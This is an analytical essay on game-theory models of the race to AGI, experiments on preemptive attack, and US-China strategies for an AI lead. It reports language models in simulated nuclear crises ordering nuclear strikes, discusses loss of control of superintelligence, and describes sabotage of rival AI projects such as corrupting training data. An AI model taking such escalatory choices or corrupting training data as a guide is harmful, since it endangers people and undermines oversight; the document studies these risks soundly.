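Teams in the Armstrong model choose how careful to be, but they cannot agree to stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

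The country that gets AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either country accelerates, the added danger lowers each country's payoff by $c$. A country that accelerates alone wins with probability $1 - x$, where $x$ is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

Accelerating while the other country does not is worth

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c$$

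more than holding back. If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is negative, they are in a stag hunt. For example, if $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 0.25, the extra chance of winning is worth 2, so the game is a stag hunt when $c$ is more than 2.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose $c$ is only 1, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. In rounds without AGI, let each country earn 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. If both countries respond to any acceleration by racing from then on, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%. Countries can therefore stop holding back because they come to believe AGI is near, even if nothing else has changed. The example assumes that countries earn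 more from ordinary AI when both hold back. If faster development brings in more money before AGI arrives, restraint is harder to keep.

An online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes the case for a stag hunt with fewer variables. Let $W$ be the gain from winning safely, $D$ the loss from disaster and $q$ the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds while its rival pauses can expect $(1-q)W - qD$, which is less than 0 when

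$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

Above this threshold, each side prefers to pause if the other will. But if the other side builds, each prefers to build too, because the danger exists anyway and building gives it a chance to win. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

The essay responds partly to Hunter Ash, who argued that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives a threshold of 50% only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold is far lower for someone who thinks a disaster would be much worse. In the formula, it doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

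This last point is correct but easy to misread, because fear of losing still affects how much trust a pause requires. The earlier formula, $p^* = L/(L+G)$, gives the chance of restraint that each side must see in the other. Let $\ell$ be the loss from a rival's safe victory, and let each side have an even chance if both build. Then

$$L = \frac{(1-q)(W + \ell)}{2}, \qquad G = qD - (1-q)W$$

With $W$ at 1 and $D$ at 9, the trust required is as follows.

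| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if losing is as bad as disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

In the right-hand column, enmity is 1. At a 20% chance of losing control, both columns describe a stag hunt, but a side that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause would pause in one column and build in the other. Just above the 10% threshold, almost any doubt that the rival will pause is enough to start a race. The essay therefore shows that a mutual pause can be stable, but it doesn't show that frightened rivals would reach one.

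### Testing the argument

The argument also holds only if both sides roughly agree on $q$. Suppose $D$ is nine times $W$, and the United States puts $q$ at 20% while China puts it at 5%. China would then want to build even if it were sure the United States would pause. The United States would have to expect this, so it would build too. Each side also needs to know what the other believes, but a government that wants its rival to stop has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

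Estimates of $D/W$ can differ as much as estimates of $q$. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Whether this is above the threshold depends on how they value victory. One reader replied that an individual leader might expect powerful AI to save him from ageing and death. Someone who thought winning was half as good as disaster was bad would have a threshold of 33%.

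A pause also needs verification, as the author acknowledges. In a stag hunt, a treaty wouldn't strictly need punishments, but each side would need evidence that the other would keep to it. The table suggests that this evidence would have to be very good if enmity is high.

Finally, the model assumes that nothing happens during a pause, which may understate the case for restraint. If researchers use the time to make AI safer, the pause has some value $v$, and the threshold becomes $(W - v)/(W + D)$. With $W$ at 1, $D$ at 9 and $v$ at 0.5, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. But a pause could also do harm, for instance if a third country kept working or if people died of diseases that AI would have cured. If $v$ is −0.5, the threshold rises to 15%.

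I think the stag-hunt argument refutes the claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. It gives much less support to the claim that agreement is achievable, because agreement depends on trust and on shared estimates of the danger.

### A rival that is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, reaches a much darker conclusion. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. The prize is $V$, deployment costs $I$, and the AI is safe with probability $\pi$. If it is unsafe, both countries lose $D$. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect:

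$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose $V$ is 100, $I$ is 10, $D$ is 200 and $\pi$ is one half. The leader's expected payoff is −60 and the follower's is −100, so each country rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the suicide region. It grows as $D$ rises, because a larger disaster makes deployment worse than no deployment in more cases but doesn't make either country wait.

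Tan's calculation leaves out a third possibility, that neither country deploys and both get 0. He explains that he is modelling a race already under way, in which a country assumes its rival will accelerate, whereas the RAND essay models the choice before the race starts. Tan's countries therefore see no chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is a bad choice under that belief in any stag hunt, so his result is compatible with the essay's and doesn't show that rivals must lose trust in each other.

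A country feels more pressure to deploy first if it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it thinks its own AI is 50% likely to be safe and its rival's only 40%, it expects that going first will reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. With $D$ at 200, that adds 20 to the value of leading. The more such a country fears a disaster, the more it wants to deploy first.

One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 48% of it for deployment to fall to the level that is best for both countries together. This remedy faces the commitment problem, because the winner would have to hand over almost half of its gains after becoming strong enough to refuse.

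### When one side is ahead

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that the stronger side would keep. The leader shares some of its older discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to work towards the decisive breakthrough. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help.

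In the model, each side does research over many periods. Discoveries come at random, and any of them may turn out to be the breakthrough. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the pact, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery it gives the other side an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

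Paying the laggard money would not work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

The size of the gap matters most when the stakes of the breakthrough are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the laggard would race however far behind it was. In one worked example, the winner gains 1 in every later period and the other side loses 4. The pact then holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather race than share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When ordinary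 advances are worth less, a large gap can avert the race even without a pact, because the laggard may give up. When they are worth too much, no gap makes a pact possible.

The laggard in this bargain accepts that its rival will reach the breakthrough first and that it will be permanently worse off as a result. It agrees because it would probably lose anyway and the shared technology is worth having. A government that expected the winner to destroy it would probably keep racing until it was much further behind, and by then the leader might see no reason to share.

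Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, ask when unequal rivals would each choose to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing it until it is shown to be safe. A country in their model either pauses, which makes it completely safe, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four outcomes are possible:

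- If both sides think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does.
- If both fear it less than they fear losing, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, both may pause or both may race, depending on trust.
- The leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful rival.

The last outcome does not appear in models where the sides are identical. A leader that slows down for good reasons may encourage a laggard that had been losing hope. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage and when both sides are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

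They concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because experts and the public are becoming more worried. That is plausible, though public opinion affects the race only if it changes what leaders want. The 15% figure is also open to doubt, because it comes from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely, and because it stays the same however hard the two sides race.

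### What the models leave out

Enmity is a fixed number in all these models, so they leave out how each side's actions can change it. In the historical cases, Tirpitz's fleet made Britain more hostile to Germany, and Gorbachev's troop cuts made the Soviet Union less frightening to the West. A team that skimps on safety to beat its rival might make the rival more afraid of it, and so less careful. A team that made a sacrifice to reassure its rival might have the opposite effect, as in Kydd's model.

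The models also leave out most of the ways in which the sides can be wrong about each other. In them, a team may not know its rival's capability, but it always knows what the rival wants and how much the rival hates it. The fears of 1914 and 1983 were mainly about intentions. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among their model's limitations.

None of the models allows one side to attack the other's project, although a country that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to try. The models also don't represent a complete two-stage plan, in which a team takes risks to gain a lead and later uses the lead to make its work safer. The Armstrong model covers only the second stage. Judging the whole plan would also require accounting for the danger created while gaining the lead, and the chance that the rival catches up or attacks before the leader slows down.

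In these models, each side is also a single decision-maker that adds up its gains and losses. Real governments and companies contain people who disagree, and some may refuse to take part, as Rotblat did. No team in the models holds back because it made a promise or thinks an act is wrong, so the models may overstate how quickly restraint gives way. They may also understate it, since a frightened person can race even when waiting has the better expected outcome.

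## Experiments with people and with language models

Fear and ambition are hard to separate in real rivalries, as the dispute over German motives in 1914 shows. Experimenters can separate them by designing games in which an attacker gains nothing. Some people still attack in these games, apparently out of fear alone. Other experiments imitate an AI race or a nuclear crisis, with people or language models as the players. These experiments look more like real rivalries, but they mix fear with prizes, deadlines and suggestive wording, so they are weaker evidence about fear.

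### Attacking with nothing to gain

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, had people play a game in which each of two players could attack the other. Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account, gives the payoffs. Each player can press a red button, which deducts 100 points from their own score and 1,000 from the other player's, and disables the other player's button. If nobody presses, both finish with 1,500 points, the most anyone can get. The only selfish reason to press is to stop the other player from pressing first.

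This is a stag hunt. A lone attacker finishes with 1,400 points and the victim with 500. If both try to press the button and each is equally likely to be first, each gets 950 on average. In the earlier formula for how much trust restraint requires, $L$ is therefore 450 and $G$ is 100, so a player should hold back only if they are at least 82% sure that the other will too.

Simunovic and colleagues found that the mere possibility of an attack led a significant proportion of players to strike. *What Lies Beneath* says "most" players did, a stronger claim than the experimenters make in their own summary. In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls staying passive clearly the better choice. That is true only for a player who trusts the other a good deal, because with these payoffs someone who sees a one-in-five chance of an attack does better to strike. Schelling's reciprocal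 fear of surprise attack is a plausible explanation for why players expected an attack at all, since neither had anything to gain from one.

Players might also attack out of spite. An experimenter can test for this by giving only one player a button, because that player cannot be attacked and so has no reason to strike out of fear. A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that fear led people to attack and spite did not. The experimenters also divided the players into groups on trivial grounds. Players attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders, so the fear did not depend on dislike of the other side.

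Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk studied conflict between groups and also found that defensive intentions led people to attack preemptively as well as in retaliation. Groups may act out of greed as well as fear, since Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) note in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that belonging to a group made people greedier in earlier studies. Governments and companies are groups, so games between individuals may understate their greed.

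### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them in a game with a prize, where they played companies racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earns 2.4 points instead of 1, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 instead of 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and players do not know when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end receives 100 points, or each receives 50 if they tie.

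Choosing Unsafe also raises a player's risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. It applies only to a player who wins or ties. A setback hurts only the player who took the risks, whereas a disaster in the mathematical models of AI races hits everyone.

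The rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. Restraint requires 68% trust in the other player at 60%, but only 3% at 90%. By this calculation, people should have been far more careful at 90% than at 60%.

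Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often in the 90% version than in the 60% version (they added the 10% version later), and people with more taste for gambling to choose it more often. The data supported neither prediction. One possible reason the first failed is that players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of 7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version, so the temptation was almost equally strong in both.

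### What the race experiment found afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

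The effect of race position was less clear. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead instead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence about falling behind.

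Patterns found by searching the data after an experiment need a new experiment to confirm them. If someone tests twenty patterns at the usual 5% threshold and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The response to a rival's Unsafe choice is less likely to be a chance result, because it appeared in several versions of the analysis with p-values of 0.001 or 0.002. But it may not be simple cause and effect. A player who likes to race may provoke the rival into choosing Unsafe and then choose it again, which the analysis would count as a reaction to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their figures as causal.

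They also built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. At 10% maximum risk, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival, and at 90% it starts with Safe and then copies. These results fit the idea that players respond to one another. But the model matched the participants best when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it only weakly supports any particular explanation.

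The experiment is better evidence about competition than about fear. A loser missed a prize but faced no danger from the winner. Copying an Unsafe rival usually paid better than staying Safe, so a player who cared only about money would have had reason to copy. Every player had a rival, so the data cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

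In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, replaced the people with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games.

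On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender through conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw the actions described in words, without the numbers that Payne used to score them. An action at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15% chance of going wrong and moving one to three steps further up the ladder.

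None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules encouraged it, because territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the higher step and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure seems to count every step from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats.

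Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The models' results against one another differed greatly between the two groups.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it usually escalated no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and its rivals learned that they could push it back safely. With a deadline, it escalated at least to a limited nuclear strike in every game. In one contest over mineral deposits, the side with more territory on turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won after ordering a limited nuclear strike.

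The models generally climbed the ladder through the intermediate steps, but Payne found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes made very large jumps under a deadline. In a game about the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 was fighting with conventional forces on turn 18, then skipped eight steps on turn 19 and chose several tactical nuclear strikes. It described them as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an all-out nuclear attack.

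### The "First Strike Fear" scenario

One of the scenarios with a deadline was close to a pure test of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The models were told that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. They were also told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, while "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". The time limit was 15 turns.

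In one of these games, Gemini ordered an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 on turn 4. It wrote that the window for preemptive action was closing and that GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. This was the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in the tournament. GPT-5.2 also reached that level against Gemini in this scenario, but only because the accident rule escalated the final warning it had chosen.

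Claude played the same scenario against Gemini and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a false report might start the war it was trying to prevent. By turn 4 it described the situation as a security dilemma in which each side might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack. Gemini eased off in response, and Claude then escalated gradually and won.

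These games show that a frightening description can be followed by a first strike, and that the same model may hold back when its opponent does. They also show why a frightened side might distrust such restraint, since Claude exploited Gemini's. But there were only a few games, and the instructions stated that anyone who failed to strike first would face certain destruction, so Gemini may simply have taken this as true.

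A deadline can produce the same sudden attack without fear of the rival. In the earlier calculation for staged plans, fear prompts an attack by raising $q$, the chance that the rival strikes first. But a side that is behind on the last turn gains nothing by waiting, even if $q$ is zero. GPT-5.2's strike over the mineral deposits fits the deadline explanation better.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In two of them, a player faced destruction, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and the rise of one power over another. He also reports that in earlier rounds that did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back in "First Strike Fear". This closer comparison suggests that the deadline mattered, although his list of the 21 games includes no such game. A better test would repeat one crisis in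 four versions, with and without a mortal threat, each with and without a deadline.

### Larger tests of language models

A benchmark released in August 2026 came closer to that test, with many more answers, though the models faced no opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 situations written by experts and asked each resulting question five times. In 76 of the situations, a nuclear power had to choose among no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

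Some versions of these questions added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger, then another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use significantly more often: DeepSeek-V3.2 by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 4.2 and GLM-4.7 by 4.1. The other five showed no significant change. The two sentences always appeared together, so the increase may be due to the danger to the state or just the mention of a nuclear strike. The country the model was advising made a bigger difference, with models choosing a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

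Every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, was much less restrained in Payne's games with deadlines. The difference may come from the deadlines, from having an opponent, or from rules under which escalation won territory.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This is a serious problem for Payne's results, because he had few games for each pair of models in each scenario, and GPT-5.2 might well have acted differently if it had replayed the same crisis.

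In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating fear from greed. They turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a known game, and had 15 models play against copies of themselves. A failure to cooperate in a stag hunt suggests distrust, while in a prisoner's dilemma it could also come from temptation.

On average, both sides cooperated in 57% of the stag hunts and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, but the models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 85% of stag hunts but only 18% of prisoner's dilemmas, which looks like a response to temptation. GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31% of stag hunts but 59% of prisoner's dilemmas, so it often failed to cooperate even when it had no reason to exploit the other side. Distrust is a natural explanation, though the model might also have misunderstood the scenario. Wording mattered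 here too. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time.

They also tested several remedies on six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of good outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Promises were less reliable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. When the players could exchange messages, crashes rose from 6% to 26%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight. Here reassurance gave the other side a reason to press its advantage, as the deterrence model predicts.

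### From games to governments

The people in these experiments risked small sums at most. With such low stakes, the experiments may understate fear, because nobody faced ruin, but they may also understate restraint, because nobody else would suffer from a reckless choice. Eisenhower pictured the Soviet Union in ruins when he considered preventive war, and players with a red button had no comparable destruction to consider. The players also had no advisers, no allies and little time. In the AI-race experiment, 44% of the participants were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Their nationalities are no reason to dismiss the results, but few of the participants are likely to have run a technology company.

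Language models raise a different problem because they were trained on human writing, including a great deal about the Cold War. When Claude describes a security dilemma or Gemini uses a reputation for unpredictability against its rival, it may be repeating Jervis or Schelling rather than providing independent support for their theories. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently given the same background. This shows that the Cold War setting did not determine their choices, but all three could still have drawn on the same books. The models' written explanations also may not reveal why they acted, since a model can give a convincing reason for a choice that had another cause.

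The results also become outdated quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and the August benchmark included only a few models more recent than his. Its findings apply to the particular versions tested, and a company can change how a model behaves in a crisis by training it differently.

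## The United States and China: plans to gain a lead in AI first and show restraint later

Some American writers want the United States to race towards powerful AI now so that it can be careful later. In their plans, the United States and its allies would build a large lead over China, use part of it to work on safety, and then offer China a settlement. China would have to rely on American promises just as it was losing the power to enforce them. No country has reached that point yet, so the evidence is limited to the plans, the arguments about them, and what the two governments have said and done.

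### Two plans for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, published his plan in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his online book *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He fears that authoritarian governments would use it for conquest abroad and total control at home.

His argument for racing is partly about safety. He expects the worst danger to come during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do AI research themselves and improve very quickly. If two rivals went through it neck and neck, each would drop its precautions for fear that the other would finish first. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of that time to make its systems safe.

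The United States would therefore first protect its laboratories from spies and build its lead. During the intelligence explosion, it would use some of that lead to work on safety. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

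Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would share the benefits with more and more countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union ceased to exist. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that such language gives the Chinese and Russian governments good reason to worry.

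Both plans face the commitment problem. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would give up its bid for superintelligence in return for a promise the United States could break at any time. The Baruch Plan also left the main American concession until last. Amodei's version is a little better because countries that joined early would receive benefits early, and others could see whether the coalition kept its word, but adversaries would still join last, when the coalition had the least need for their cooperation.

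A lead is also easy to lose. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could wipe out much of an American lead at little cost. Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the weights, China keeps pace, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Even a secure lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time to make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would want a safety regime. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. Fear of the rival also discourages restraint, because each month spent on safety shortens the lead by a month.

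Other critics object to the plans as a whole. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. An online essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that Aschenbrenner's account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by teaching governments to treat AI as a matter of national survival. This objection has some merit, since Chinese officials can read the plan too. But if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, governments would probably have recognized that without reading Aschenbrenner.

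In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote more about what the winners should not do. The Decoder summarises its main demand as a rule that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule might reassure citizens of democracies, but it gives China no way to enforce it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China would not wait for an American offer. An American superintelligence would threaten China's survival if the United States lost control of it, and would put China at the mercy of the United States if it did not. China therefore has a reason to stop the American project before it is finished, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured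 destruction of the nuclear age, and believe that it already exists.

They describe a ladder of actions that a state could take against a rival's project:

1. It spies on the developers, for instance by hacking their phones or workplace messages.
2. It secretly damages the project by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
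4. It attacks the data centres or power plants physically.
5. It threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

They doubt that physical attacks would be necessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the steps of the ladder clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. Finally, they want an understanding that nobody will fortify a data centre, because a project that nobody could attack would end the standoff. They compare this understanding to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

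In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a government "Manhattan Project" for AI. The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" opposes the idea, mainly because satellites would easily find such a project and China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters anyone depends on how likely it is to work and how much it would hurt. Let $m$ be the chance that rivals stop a bid for dominance, $V$ the value of succeeding and $K$ the loss if they wreck the project. The bid is worth making if

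$$(1-m)V > mK, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < \frac{V}{V+K}$$

Nuclear retaliation makes the loss $K$ so large that even a small chance of it deters. A state whose project is sabotaged loses only the project. If dominance is worth nine times as much as the project, rivals need at least a 90% chance of stopping the project to deter the attempt. If they notice a dangerous project 90% of the time and can then disable it 80% of the time, their overall chance is 72%, and the bid for dominance still looks worthwhile. Repeated attacks would raise that chance, but never above 90%, because rivals cannot sabotage a project they have not noticed.

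### Would the steps hold?

Noticing the right project may be difficult. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, and a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm that changes nothing visible from outside. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list monitoring rival projects and defining thresholds among the problems that technology alone cannot solve.

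It is much harder to tell when an AI project becomes destabilising than to recognise a nuclear explosion. A government may attack a harmless project if it acts early, or act too late if it waits. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any of its rivals considers its project an unacceptable risk, which lets the most nervous government set the threshold for sabotage. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of attacking a harmless project because they mistake it for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 49%.

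Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will try to fix the bug and run the training again. Once it has learned to expect sabotage, it may also blame its rival for a real bug.

Rivals can make up for an unreliable threat by threatening a larger loss. With a 72% chance of success and the same value of dominance, the total loss would have to be at least 3.5 times as large as the project alone to deter the bid. This gives rivals a reason to threaten things other than AI, but such threats are also the most likely to lead to war between nuclear powers.

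Nuclear strategists found that a standoff is safer when each side's weapons are protected, even if its cities are not. For now, a data centre is more like a city than a weapon. Destroying it hurts the owner, but the owner can still retaliate with its existing hackers and missiles. If AI became the main tool for cyberattacks, data centres would be weapons too. They would be as exposed as the Soviet missiles that stood on open pads around 1960, and each side would have a reason to strike before its own data centres were destroyed. The agreement not to fortify data centres would make this problem worse.

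Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. The best-known precedent, the computer worm Stuxnet, damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium and set the programme back but did not end it. States will probably spy on and quietly sabotage rival projects whether or not this deters anyone, because both are cheap. These measures are much less likely to make a government give up an advantage it thinks is decisive.

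### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and governments know this, rivals would have good reason to attack an American project. The United States could avoid an attack only if rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if rivals thought they might win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If rivals thought they could win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

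Loss of control would also be more dangerous under these assumptions, because the system would be able to defeat the armed forces of a great power. Its advantage would probably be decisive only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed would also leave its makers little time to develop precautions.

Their last argument is that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a race to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

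Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the earlier formula, holding back is then the better choice for a side that sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will hold back too. They say inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still provide enough trust.

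In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build it. Inspectors could change its mind only by making it more than 90% confident that China would not build its own.

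The two figures differ because racing is almost as bad as defeat in the first example but 90% safe in the second. If the danger of war and of tyranny at home raised the total risk of building to 50%, restraint would require just over 50% trust. Governments that accept the paper's account of the dangers therefore need much less trust than governments that don't.

### The reply that a rival will race anyway

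Supporters of racing answer that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only hand China the victory. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related argument against a voluntary pause. They say that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

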